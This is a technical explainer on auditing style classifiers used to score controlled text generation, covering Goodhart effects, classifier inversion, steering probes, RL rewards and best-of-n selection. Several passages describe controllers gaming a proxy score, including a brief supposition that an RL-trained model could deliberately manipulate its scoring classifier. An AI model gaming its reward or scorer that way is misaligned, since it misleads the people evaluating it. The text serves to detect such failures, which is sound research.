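# How style classifiers fail when they are used to score controlled text generation, and how to audit them

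## What a style classifier's score measures and how optimisation breaks it

Controllable text generation is the task of making a language model write with a chosen property, such as a topic, a sentiment or the manner of a particular author. Formality is a much-studied case. For example, the informal sentence "Gotta see both sides of the story." can be rewritten as "You have to consider both sides of the story.", which keeps the meaning but changes the register. This pair comes from *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset* (Rao and Tetreault, 2018), the paper that introduced the standard corpus for formality rewriting.

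A *controller* is any method that pushes a language model's output towards a chosen style. Controllers include prompts, further training, changes to how the model picks its next word, and *activation steering*, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it writes. Many controllers have an adjustable *control strength*, which in steering is the multiplier on the vector. In one example, *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) steers a model that has been prompted for an email inviting a friend to dinner. The email opens with "Hey" at a multiplier of −16, while at +16 it opens with "Dear" and extends "a warm invitation".

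Reading thousands of outputs to judge how formal they are is slow, so researchers usually use a *style classifier*, a second model that takes a text and returns a label or score for its style. But a controller can raise this score without making the text more formal, and the score alone does not show whether this has happened.

### How a formality classifier is built

Rao and Tetreault built GYAFC, a corpus of about 110,000 pairs of informal and formal sentences, from Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer forum. They discarded questions, sentences with web addresses, and anything shorter than 5 words or longer than 25, and used an earlier classifier to find the informal sentences. They then sampled 53,000 of these from each of two domains (entertainment and music, family and relationships) and paid crowd workers to write one formal version of each. More experienced workers wrote four rewrites,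 called *human references*, of each test sentence.

"Formal" in GYAFC therefore means "more formal than the sentence it came from". On a scale from −3 (very informal) to +3 (very formal), raters gave a sample of the original sentences an average of −1.23 and the references an average of 0.38, which is closer to "neutral" than to "somewhat formal". Many of the edits are small. In 50 rewrites that Rao and Tetreault inspected by hand, workers changed capitalisation in 46% and punctuation in 40%.

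To turn such pairs into a classifier, a researcher takes a pretrained language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which converts a text *x* into a vector *h*(*x*), and adds a small output layer:

p(formal | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h(x) + b)))

Fine-tuning adjusts *w*, *b* and usually the whole underlying model until *p* is close to 1 on the formal sentences and close to 0 on the informal ones. A threshold then converts *p* into a label. For instance, *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) uses an off-the-shelf classifier fine-tuned on GYAFC and counts an output as formal if *p* is above 0.5. The main result is usually the share of outputs that receive the intended label.

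These classifiers do well on held-out GYAFC sentences. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) report 94.8% accuracy for a RoBERTa model in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*. But *p* is the probability that a text belongs to the formal class, not a measure of how formal it is. A text can score 0.99 without being very formal if it clearly resembles the formal side of the training set.

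A *regressor* comes closer to measuring an amount. Its training data are graded human ratings, and its output is a predicted rating. In *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer*, Lai, Mao and colleagues (2022) built both kinds on the same BERT base: a classifier from GYAFC labels, and a regressor from an older set of sentences that people had rated from −3 to +3. They also cut those ratings in two, treated everything up to +1 as informal, and trained a second binary classifier on the result. It reached a test accuracy of 58.6%, against 94.4% for the classifier trained on GYAFC. Where the label-maker draws the line is part of what a binary classifier measures. (How well either kind agrees with human raters is a separate matter, for the tests on text of known style.)

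### Why the classifier became the standard score

A classifier takes few resources to run, gives the same text the same score every time, and lets researchers compare results across papers. Lai and colleagues surveyed 45 style transfer papers from three years of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, and found that more than 80% used a style classifier. In an earlier survey by Krishna and colleagues, 14 of 23 papers had used the same kind of small convolutional network. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) still call a trained classifier the de facto approach, but note that it needs training data for every style and does not measure how strongly a text shows a style.

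Steering research has inherited the habit. Most of the examples from late 2026 concern properties other than formality, but the scoring works in the same way:

- Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, define the success of steering as the change in an external classifier's score for toxicity or emotion, compared with the unsteered model.
- *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) reports the share of texts that a sentiment classifier assigns to the target polarity.
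- *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports a sentiment classifier's probability of "positive" minus its probability of "negative".
- Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, steer towards "sophisticated language", the nearest of these targets to formality, and score it with a DeBERTa classifier. The classifier and the controller learned from the same synthetic conversations.

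*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It steers formality and scores it with an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to rate texts. The judge's rating is combined with a relevance score using a harmonic mean, so a formal but irrelevant answer scores low. An LLM judge is still an automatic proxy, and optimisation can break it too.

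An audit should check whether the controller had any access to the *scoring classifier*, whose output a paper reports as its result. A *guiding classifier* is one the controller uses during training, to generate text or to select outputs. The evaluation is *circular* if one model does both jobs, or if the scoring classifier picked the outputs it later scores.

*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) reports a score that it flags as circular. The task is to write storm passages whose intensity follows a planned curve. A *probe*, a small model that takes a language model's internal activations as input instead of its text, both selects the passages and scores them. By the probe's score, the correlation with the planned curve is 0.96 for adaptive steering and 0.36 for plain prompting. An artist's ratings of a set of generated passages gave 0.88 and 0.29. Adaptive steering still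 ranked higher, so circularity does not prove that a result is false, but the probe's 0.96 could not have established this result alone.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a pattern in the data tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say more exactly that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal *G* and its proxy *M* collapse. Here *G* is the formality that a careful reader would find in a text, and *M* is the classifier's score. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways this collapse can happen, which often occur together. The formality examples below are illustrations, except where they cite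 data.

**Regressional Goodhart** occurs when selecting for a high score also selects for noise. Suppose the classifier's score *M* is the true formality *G* plus noise. If we generate a hundred rewrites of a sentence and keep the one with the highest score, it is probably more formal than average, but noise probably raised its score too, perhaps through a word that happens to be common in GYAFC's formal sentences. If *G* and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected true gain is the measured gain times var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(noise)). With equal variances, half the measured gain is noise on average.

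This is the mild variant, since formality still rises with the score, but it stays mild only while large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same additive model and shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, *M* and *G* become negatively correlated among the top values of *M*. A classifier that is nearly always right but occasionally very wrong can be a worse target than one that is always slightly off, because selecting for high scores favours the texts it gets very wrong.

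In the **extremal** variant, optimisation carries the text outside the region where the relationship between score and style was checked. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. If a formality vector is turned up far enough, the model may write "pursuant hereto the aforementioned heretofore pursuant". This is *degenerate text*, which is output that has broken down into repetition, fragments or unrelated material. GYAFC contains no such string among its formal or informal sentences. The classifier has only those two labels, so it assigns whichever one lies on the text's side of the boundary. That label is arbitrary, even when its probability is close to 1.

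Generated text can fall outside a classifier's training distribution while it is still fluent. The informal sentences in GYAFC come from a forum and are 5 to 25 words long, so a fluent three-paragraph email produced by steering is outside what a GYAFC classifier learned from.

**Causal** failure can occur when a controller directly changes features that correlate with formality but do little to produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be longer. If so, selecting for length makes answers longer but not better. In GYAFC, the obvious candidates for such features are capital letters and full stops.

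Rao and Tetreault's results allow a rough comparison of how human raters and an automatic formality scorer respond to surface edits. One of their baselines applies fixed rules that capitalise, expand contractions, remove repeated punctuation and replace listed slang. These rules raised the human formality rating from −1.23 to −0.59, about 40% of the way to the human references. They raised the automatic score from −1.00 to −0.34, about 56% of the way on the scorer's own scale. Surface edits do make a sentence somewhat more formal to readers, but the scorer over-rewards them, so a controller optimised against it will find these easy gains first.

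The **adversarial** variant needs a second agent with its own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. A developer who trains a model by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's probability as the reward, creates a similar incentive. If starting every reply with "I would like to express" raises that probability, training will reinforce the phrase. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set aside deliberate manipulation of the scorer on the grounds that its models, from 2022, were not capable enough. The agent can also be a person, such as a researcher who picks a checkpoint for its classifier score because reviewers will look at that score.

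### Three failures behind the same high score

When a classifier labels 95% of a paper's outputs as formal but a reader finds them unconvincing, the mismatch has three quite different possible causes, and each needs a different fix. People tend to call all three Goodhart's law.

**The classifier was inaccurate before any optimisation.** In *Casual as an Anchor*, Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran a conventional formality classifier over the roughly 100,000 sentences that GYAFC labels formal, and it classified 91.1% of them as formal. They then had GPT-4o judge a sample of 1,000 against a strict definition of formal language, with features such as hedging and nominalisation, and only 98 met it. No controller was involved, so the gap cannot be a Goodhart effect.

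Yu and colleagues attribute the 91.1% to the classifier's own training on traditional datasets, so it may show little more than that the classifier agrees with the kind of labels it learned from. The other number depends on the strict definition, which much ordinary careful prose would not meet. The human average of 0.38 for GYAFC's references is stronger evidence that a classifier trained on these labels detects whether text has been tidied up more than whether it is formal.

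A classifier can be inaccurate in this way and still score very well on a test. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell two Bible translations apart, using different passages from each. It scored 94.9% on test data arranged in the same way. When both translations covered the same passages, accuracy fell to 55.3%, barely above chance, because the classifier had learned the content and not the style. GYAFC's paired sentences offer some protection against this problem, but a classifier trained to separate, say, legal filings from tweets has no such protection.

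**The classifier is accurate on ordinary text but wrong on optimised text.** Only this case is a *Goodhart failure* in the strict sense, where optimising for a score raises it without a matching rise in what it was meant to measure. The classifier can pass every test on ordinary sentences and still fail here, because the controller's search finds errors that those tests miss.

The closest recent illustration comes from author style, where the scorer is a similarity between embeddings (vectors that represent a text's style) rather than a formality classifier. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) finds that a model simply told to imitate a sample of an author's writing earns high style scores by copying the sample's wording. Tran and colleagues set those scores aside, and they are also wary of the results of TinyStyler, a rival system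 that beat theirs on one of three style metrics. TinyStyler relies on embeddings trained with an objective related to that metric, which may favour its score. It also expands short texts to between 2.3 and 4.4 times their original length, and longer outputs contain more text for the metric to match. The copying is well documented, but TinyStyler's advantage on the metric is only suspected. The automatic scores could not settle the question, so Tran and colleagues turned to preference judgements.

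**The text has the target style but is worse in other ways.** The classifier is right about the style, but its score doesn't measure the damage to the rest of the text. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered every token away from toxicity on ordinary instructions, perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is to a language model) rose from 23.0 to 41.2, and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.91 to 0.68. When Gurgurov and colleagues combined a constant-strength vector for language with one for behaviour, average accuracy on general-knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 70.7% to 41.6%. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes existing evaluations of steering as fragmented, with each benchmark covering only some of the relevant dimensions. In rewriting tasks, the main loss is in *content preservation*, the degree to which the rewrite keeps the meaning of its source.

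A worked example shows how to separate these failures. Suppose the classifier passes 95 of 100 controlled outputs, and careful readers reject 35 of those 95 as not formal. The same readers then judge 95 ordinary sentences that the classifier also passed, drawn from a pool with a similar share of formal text. If they reject about 35 again, the classifier was already inaccurate before the controller was used, and the remedy is better labels. If they reject 5, the other 30 errors appeared with the controller, which points to a Goodhart failure once the auditor has ruled out a change of genre or length. If the readers had instead accepted all 95 controlled outputs as formal but found that 30 no longer meant what the source meant, replacing the classifier would not help.

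## Trace how the controller was fitted to the classifier

The auditor first needs to know which checkpoint scored the outputs, and every point in the pipeline where that model, or a closely related one, influenced the generated text. Papers often describe only one such point, but the auditor can usually find the rest in the code.

The routes below are listed from most to least direct. A more direct route gives the controller more access to the classifier's errors, but an indirect route that researchers use hundreds of times can do as much damage as a direct one.

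### Gradients from the classifier

The most direct method is to differentiate the classifier's output and follow the gradient. Fan, Li and Wei (2022), in *Gradient-guided Unsupervised Text Style Transfer via Contrastive Learning*, describe the usual recipe for rewriting. An encoder turns the sentence into a latent vector *z*, a classifier predicts the style from *z*, and each step edits the vector:

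z ← z − ω ∇L(z)

Here *L* is the classifier's loss for the target style and ω is the step size. A decoder then turns the edited vector back into a sentence.

Fan and colleagues point out that this procedure closely resembles an adversarial attack on the classifier. An edit can flip the predicted label while the decoded sentence stays the same. They call this case "Attack", and the case where neither label nor sentence changes "Keep". They measure robustness as Keep / (Keep + Attack), which is the share of edits preserving the sentence that also preserve the label. Very small steps push this ratio towards 1 for any classifier, so they compare classifiers at matched rates of label change.

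Their remedy is a classifier that compares each sentence with ten examples of the target style and ten of the other. It was less prone to these false flips than a plain classifier, but the decoded text improved only slightly. On Yelp reviews, where the style was sentiment, accuracy rose from 88.2% to 89.3%, as measured by a separate classifier on the decoded sentences.

An auditor can recognise this route in code by a backward pass through the classifier during generation, and in a paper usually by the terms "classifier guidance", "latent optimisation" and "inversion". The auditor should then check that the evaluation script passes the decoded text to the scorer, because if it passes *z*, every "Attack" case counts as a success. The scorer should also be a different model from the one that supplied the gradient.

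### Gradient search with nothing to restrain it

Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, ran this kind of search with no other term in the objective, and scored the text with classifiers not used in the search. Their system controls a language model through a *concept code*, a vector with one block of 32 numbers for each attribute. An encoder computes the code from a text, a small classifier (a "head") predicts each attribute from its block, and another module feeds the code into the language model's layers.

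During training, the code comes from a real review. At generation time there is only a list of wanted attributes, so *classifier inversion* supplies the code. It starts from the heads' weights for the wanted labels, then adjusts the code over 50 gradient steps so that the heads predict those labels.

The main test used restaurant reviews with four attributes (sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense) and did not include formality. Random guessing would average 42.5% across the four, with 50% on each of the three two-way attributes and 20% on the five-way cuisine label.

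The search got the heads to predict the target labels, but the generated text scored 41.5% with LLaMA-3.2 1B, 43.0% with the smallest GPT-2, 45.3% with Qwen-2.5 1.5B and 46.9% with GPT-2 Medium. One output, meant to be a negative review of a bar, mostly repeated "class", "kids" and "special". An LLM judge rated none of 20 samples from the smallest GPT-2 as a fluent review. Nine were repetitive or incoherent, and 11 were grammatical but off topic. The training metrics had looked good throughout, and extra optimisation did not help. The best score over 12 combinations of step size and step count, with up to 1,000 steps, was 47.0%.

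The heads are reliable on codes that the encoder produces from real text, but the search had moved outside that region, which is a case of extremal Goodhart. Bing and Shao measured this with a Mahalanobis distance, which here is the distance from the average training code in standard deviations. Inverted codes lay at 3.3 (GPT-2) and 3.7 (LLaMA), against about 1.0 for the codes of real reviews. They were also farther from their ten nearest training codes, at an average distance of 17.6 against 4.5 on GPT-2 and 10.2 against 2.4 on LLaMA. Inside LLaMA, the out-of-range code changed the hidden states by 3.3 times their size at the first layer and by 85 times at the last.

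If distance is the problem, a penalty on distance should help, and it did:

| How the system obtained the code | GPT-2 124M | LLaMA-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion alone | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Inversion, with a penalty for distance from the average code | 57.5% | 52.9% |
| Inversion, with a penalty for distance from the target label's average code | 60.7% | 52.7% |
| Sampling from a learned distribution of codes (a normalising flow) | 57.2% | 70.0% |
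| Label prior | 67.7% | 81.7% |

These figures are for attribute combinations that appeared in training, and the third row comes from a subset of 312 reviews. The first penalty also cut perplexity from about 130 to about 20. Another version penalised only codes more than two standard deviations from the centre and still raised accuracy by 8.5 to 9 points, so the gain did not come merely from pulling every code to the centre.

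The penalised searches still trailed the *label prior* by 7 to 29 points. The prior is a small network that predicts the average code of real reviews with the wanted labels. It takes under a minute to fit and never uses the heads' gradients. Its advantage seems to come from averaging. Codes for reviews with identical labels vary a lot, and text generated from a single review's code reflects that review's peculiarities. When Bing and Shao averaged the codes of 256 real reviews with the same labels, they matched the prior to within 0.4 points. On the one strictly matched model, however, the prior scored 61.5% on an unseen combination, against 68.7% for the best published system.

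The broken text also revealed a flaw in the independent classifiers. One test set contained only the combination of negative, male, American and present tense. On this set, the inverted codes for LLaMA produced text with a perplexity of about 1,181, yet it scored 64.2%. The same models scored 41.3% on the other 39 combinations. When the text was incoherent, the classifiers tended to predict "negative", "male", "present" and some cuisine other than American. Three of these four defaults happened to match the target. Gender accuracy was exactly 100% in all five runs, and cuisine accuracy was 5%.

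A second case is harder to explain. On a two-way sentiment task, text from inverted codes had a perplexity of 432, against 17 for text from the codes of real reviews. A DistilBERT classifier scored it at 0.500, which is chance, but a RoBERTa classifier gave it 0.916. Bing and Shao attribute this to a default prediction of "positive", but a classifier that always predicted "positive" would get every negative target wrong, and this one got 83% of them right. More likely, some sentiment-bearing words survived in the garbled text and the RoBERTa model responded to them. In either case, near-unreadable text scored close to the 0.950 that a published system received from the same classifier.

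An auditor should ask for a separate score for each target label, over a balanced set of targets. A formality classifier that defaults to "formal" on strange input would make a broken informal-to-formal controller look excellent, and many papers test only that direction.

The collapse was shown only for bare inversion in one family of systems. Most gradient-guided controllers add a fluency term or something similar, and the gains from the penalties suggest that such terms help.

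### Scores computed from the steered activations

Activation steering can produce the same gap between vector and text, because the controller may change the activations that the scorer takes as input. Suppose a linear probe computes the log-odds of "formal" from an activation *a* as *w* · *a* + *b*. Adding a steering vector *v*, scaled by α, to *a* changes the log-odds by α(*w* · *v*), whatever words the model then writes. If *w* and *v* come from the same labelled examples, they will normally point in similar directions, so the score rises almost by construction.

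Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) include a score of this kind in *Curveball Steering*. Their method replaces the straight steering vector with a curved path through activation space, which they fit to pairs of contrasting responses. They train linear classifiers on the activation datasets and apply them to the steered activations at the last layer and the last token of the response. They steer at an earlier layer, which is layer 10 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The layers in between can transform the shift, but residual connections also carry part of it through unchanged.

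Raval and colleagues offer this only as an additional measure. Their main results for traits such as humour and rudeness come from an LLM judge that rates the text, and they describe the classifier scores as similar to the judge's. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) also has an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, rate from 0 to 10 how strongly the target attributes appear in the steered text. Comparing probe scores with ratings of the text is necessary because a probe's score on steered activations could otherwise show only that the intervention took place.

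In code, the warning sign is a scorer that takes hidden states from the steered forward pass. An auditor can easily fix this by saving the generated text, running it through the unsteered model and applying the probe to those activations. Any remaining score must then come from the text.

### A classifier term in the sampling objective

Some controllers never differentiate the classifier but still consult it while they sample. They draw text *x* from a distribution of the form

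p_λ(x) ∝ p_LM(x) · c(x)^λ

where *p_LM* is the language model's probability, *c*(*x*) is the classifier's probability of the target style, and λ is the control strength. FUDGE approximates this one word at a time, while Mix and Match, a system from 2022, works on whole sentences.

Differentiating the average log-score with respect to λ gives

d/dλ E_λ[log c(x)] = Var_λ[log c(x)] ≥ 0

So if the sampler is accurate, a higher λ can never lower the average log-score. This holds for every classifier, including one that responds only to full stops. A plot of the guiding classifier's score rising with λ therefore shows that the sampler works and nothing about style. (Such curves become useful with a second measure on the same axes.)

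The gain may also fail to carry over to another classifier. Bing and Shao quote results from the benchmark they used, where FUDGE scored 41.7% on unseen combinations of the four review attributes and PPLM, an older method that uses classifier gradients during decoding, scored 42.5%, both at chance. Controlling four attributes at once is hard for methods this old, but other systems using the same GPT-2 Medium model reached 64% to 69%.

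In a codebase, this route appears as a weight on a classifier or "energy" term in the decoding settings, or as an accept-or-reject step that calls the classifier. The auditor should compare the name of that classifier's checkpoint with the one in the evaluation script.

### The classifier as a reward

When a controller is trained by reinforcement learning, the classifier's influence is stored in the controller's weights, so inspecting the generation step won't reveal it. In *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026) train a model to rewrite text at five levels of sentiment and four levels of readability, from elementary school to college. Readability is the closer of the two to formality. Their pipeline uses the scorer three times.

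1. **As a filter.** GPT-4o-mini writes the training examples, and the scorer decides which ones to keep. If a rewrite misses the target level, GPT-4o-mini tries again, up to ten times, before the researchers discard the source text.
2. **As a reward.** After ordinary fine-tuning, the model trains with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 0.5 *R*_sent + 0.3 *R*_lex + 0.2 *R*_cons. For sentiment, *R*_sent is the classifier's probability of the target level. *R*_lex rewards vocabulary typical of that level, and *R*_cons rewards similarity to the source.
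3. **As the result.** The primary metric, H-Re, is 0.5 *R*_sent + 0.5 *R*_lex. This is the reward again, with new weights and without the term that protects the content.

The readability scorer is the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which depends only on words per sentence and syllables per word. The formula defines the four levels, supplies the reward and serves as a metric. The only reported metric not based on the reward's components is ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the source, not style.

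The full system improved on GPT-4o-mini's H-Re from 0.33 to 0.45 for sentiment and from 0.27 to 0.37 for readability. Most of this gain came from fine-tuning on the filtered examples, which had already reached 0.43 and 0.34 before any reinforcement learning. An auditor who checked only the reward function would therefore miss the filter.

The baseline is also weak. GPT-4o-mini got one attempt and a short instruction to rewrite the text for a given level. When the same model wrote the training examples, it had detailed instructions (for five stars, "use highly positive words") and up to ten attempts. A fairer baseline would give it those detailed instructions and up to ten attempts.

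One result is only partly circular, because Flesch scores improved in a run that did not use the Flesch formula as a reward. A readability model that received only the vocabulary and content rewards cut the average distance from the target Flesch score from 8.81 to 5.55, while the model rewarded with the Flesch formula and the content term reached only 6.39. However, the formula had still filtered the training data, and advanced vocabulary tends to have more syllables, which the formula counts.

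An auditor can find this route by comparing the functions that the reward and evaluation scripts import, then searching the data preparation scripts for the same model. The reward and the metric may use the same formula under different names.

### Keeping the best of *n* samples

A controller needs no gradients or training to exploit a classifier. It can generate several candidates and keep the one with the highest score, which is the regressional variant described above.

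Let the true style of a candidate be *T* ~ N(0, 1), let the classifier's error be *E* ~ N(0, 1), independent of *T*, and let the score be *P* = *T* + *E*. The score then has variance 2 and standard deviation √2. The largest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so the best of 16 scores averages 1.77 × √2 ≈ 2.50. With equal variances, the regressional formula halves this: the true style of the selected text averages about 1.25, and the rest of the apparent gain is error. An unselected candidate averages 0, so selection helped, but selection with a perfect classifier would have averaged 1.77. A worse classifier would make the result look better while selecting worse text. If the error had twice the standard deviation, the selected score would average 3.95 and the true style 0.79.

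Machine translation researchers call this problem *metric interference*. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) defines it as using the same or related metrics both to optimise and to evaluate. The paper cites earlier findings that reranking translations with a neural metric inflates that metric's scores and weakens its correlation with human judgements.

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) follows good practice by using one quality-estimation model, KIWI22, only to select translations. It evaluates them with five other metrics and adds human ratings for English to Japanese. Selection and evaluation are still not fully separate, because one of the five metrics, XCOMET, belongs to the same family of models as KIWI22.

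A style paper may have used the classifier to select its outputs if its code samples several sequences per call, sorts candidates by classifier score, or retries until the classifier accepts. Selection by a probe counts too, as in the Typhoon steering study. The paper should state the number of candidates *n*, give the baseline the same *n*, and report the score of a randomly chosen candidate alongside that of the selected one.

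### Why rare, large errors are worse

With normal errors, more selection always brings more true style, even if half the gain is illusory. Now suppose a classifier is exactly right on 99% of candidates and overrates the other 1% by 10 points, perhaps because of a stock phrase. The variance of its error is 0.99, almost the same as before, but selection behaves very differently:

| *n* | Normal error: score | Normal error: true style | Rare large error: score | Rare large error: true style |
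|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.38 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.00 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.43 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 11.50 | 1.50 |

At 16 candidates, the classifier with rare errors is the better choice. At 100, most of the selected texts are ones it misjudged, and true style falls while the score more than doubles. True style recovers somewhat at 1,000, but only because every misjudged text gets the same bonus, so selection starts to favor the misjudged texts with better true style. If larger samples kept turning up larger errors, true style might not recover.

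Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens in that limit. Write the score as *X* + *V*, where *V* is the true value and *X* an independent error. Suppose *X* is heavy-tailed (roughly, extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution) and the tail of *V* is sufficiently lighter. Then

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

When the error is heavy-tailed, texts that pass an extremely high threshold are on average no better than unselected texts, because a large error alone can put a text over the threshold. With a light-tailed error, a text that passes most likely has a high true value as well. The average true value of the selected texts then grows without bound as the threshold rises, provided *V* has no upper limit.

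Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the original. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty does not always prevent the problem. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original, by very rarely producing outputs whose reward is far too high. Training will not necessarily find such a model, but a small KL divergence does not prove that the problem is absent.

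To gauge how likely such errors are in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The score distributions were mostly consistent with light tails, though one result on random token sequences was ambiguous. Both were general-purpose reward models, not style classifiers. The theorems about thresholds also assume that error and value are independent, which they think is false in practice.

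They note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, and a style classifier's probability is bounded because it cannot exceed 1. The bound helps when a controller is trained on the average reward, since one badly overrated text can add little to the average. It doesn't help with best-of-*n* selection, which depends only on rank and so picks the same text whether it uses log-odds or probability.

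### Choosing the layer, coefficient or checkpoint

A researcher who tries many settings and reports the one with the highest score is also doing best-of-*n* selection. In a steering study, testing ten coefficients at each of eight layers already produces 80 candidates.

Raval and colleagues sweep the steering strength and report, for behaviours such as power-seeking, the maximum probability of choosing the matching answer. Such a maximum can mislead when the effect is small. If a score of 80% comes from 500 outputs, its standard error is 1.8 points, and the best of 16 equally good settings would overshoot the true score by about 3 points, or by less if the settings share prompts. For power-seeking in Llama, Raval and colleagues report gains of 47 points for the curved method and 16 for the linear one. Noise of this size could not produce that 31-point gap, but it could easily produce a difference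 between 81% and 83%.

A held-out set of prompts removes this noise but not the classifier's systematic errors. If a coefficient of 12 makes the model write phrases that the classifier overrates, it will do so on new prompts too. Only a different scorer can expose that error, whether it is used to choose the coefficient or to score the final result.

Bing and Shao chose the weight of their distance penalty by its accuracy on test data. Tuning on test data normally weakens a study, but here it favoured the penalised inversion, which still did worse than the label prior. The bias ran against their conclusion, so it makes that conclusion safer.

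Evidence that the controller was fitted to the classifier is often in a plotting notebook that takes the maximum score over a sweep of settings, or in a training script that stops early when the classifier's score peaks. The auditor should count the settings tried for each method, including the baseline, and check which score was used to choose among them.

### Shared training data and labels

A controller can have the same errors as a classifier it never calls, if both learned from the same examples. In formality work, those examples usually come from GYAFC. A steering vector computed from GYAFC's sentence pairs will pick up whatever distinguishes the formal sentences from the informal ones, including capital letters and full stops, and a classifier trained on the pairs will give higher scores for the same features.

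The best-of-16 example shows how much this can matter. Re-score the selected texts with a second classifier whose error has the same variance as the first one's and a correlation of *r* with it. The second classifier's average score will be

1.25 × (1 + r)

If the second classifier's errors are independent of the first's, it gives the true value of 1.25. At *r* = 0.5 it gives about 1.87, and at *r* = 1 it gives the same inflated 2.50 as the first. A second classifier is a better check the more its errors differ from the first's, and a new architecture trained on the same labels may not make them differ much.

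*A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) averages three classifiers to avoid depending on one, and acknowledges that training a classifier on a single dataset amplifies its bias. But its three topic classifiers, built on DistilBERT, BERT and DeBERTa, were all trained on AG News, a collection of news articles. Averaging their scores reduces errors specific to each model, but not any that come from AG News.

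*Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026) had the same problem, because its topic classifiers were all trained on AG News, and so were some of the systems they scored. To test whether this affected the results, the researchers scored the outputs again with Command R+, a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a classifier. The overall trends held, and the new scores correlated highly with the old ones. This is decent evidence that the shared data did not determine the outcome of that comparison. Shared data may matter more for formality, though, since a reader can usually recognise topic from a few content words.

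The dataset card of a published classifier normally names its training data, which the auditor can compare with the data used to fit the controller. Even when the texts differ, the labels can come from the same source, for example if one language model wrote the controller's training examples and also labelled the classifier's. LLM judges carry a related risk because they tend to favour outputs from their own model family, according to work cited in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*.

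### One benchmark for a whole field

The least direct route requires no contact between the controller and the classifier. If a field scores every new method with the same classifier for years, researchers drop the ideas that score badly, build on those that score well, and publish the best-scoring methods. This selects among papers rather than samples. It can happen without anyone intending it, and an auditor can't find it by inspecting a single codebase.

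The conditions for this exist in style transfer, because many of its papers have shared one small scoring network. Bing and Shao's results table compares nine earlier systems using the official classifiers supplied with the benchmark. This was reasonable, since scores from different classifiers are not comparable. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* also chose its classifiers partly from those that the compared systems already used.

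How much this inflates style scores is unclear, and it is probably the weakest of the routes for any single paper. It matters most when a new method beats the previous best by a point or two on an old classifier. To check for it, an auditor can score the saved outputs of the new and older systems with a classifier built later from different labels. If the older outputs are not public, the auditor can at least record how long the classifier has been in use and how many methods have been compared on it.

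## Test the classifier on text whose style is known

Once the auditor knows which checkpoint produced the scores, the easiest next step is to run it on text whose style is known and that was produced without a controller. This measures how often the classifier is wrong on ordinary text, which the auditor needs to know to tell which errors the controller added. The test can't reveal a Goodhart failure, because it involves no optimisation.

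### Score the human references

If the test set has human-written references, the auditor should score them with the same script used for the controller's outputs. A working classifier should assign most of them the target style.

In *Mix and Match*, Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022) published this check for formality. They used a public RoBERTa classifier that had played no part in generation to score 1,051 GYAFC sentences about entertainment and music. Their baselines were UNMT, an unsupervised translation system, and the variational model from *A Probabilistic Formulation of Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2020).

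| Text scored | Accepted as informal, when informal was the target | Accepted as formal, when formal was the target |
|---|---|---|
| Human references | 100.00% | 9.41% |
| Controller, more weight on style | 96.67% | 23.13% |
| Controller, more weight on meaning | 94.26% | 19.01% |
| UNMT | 99.81% | 7.64% |
| Variational model | 100.00% | 3.33% |

The percentages in the last column are consistent with 48 of 510 references and 118 of 510 controller outputs, a gap far too large to be sampling noise. Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute the column's low numbers to formal rewriting being the harder direction. That could explain why the systems score badly, but not why the human references do.

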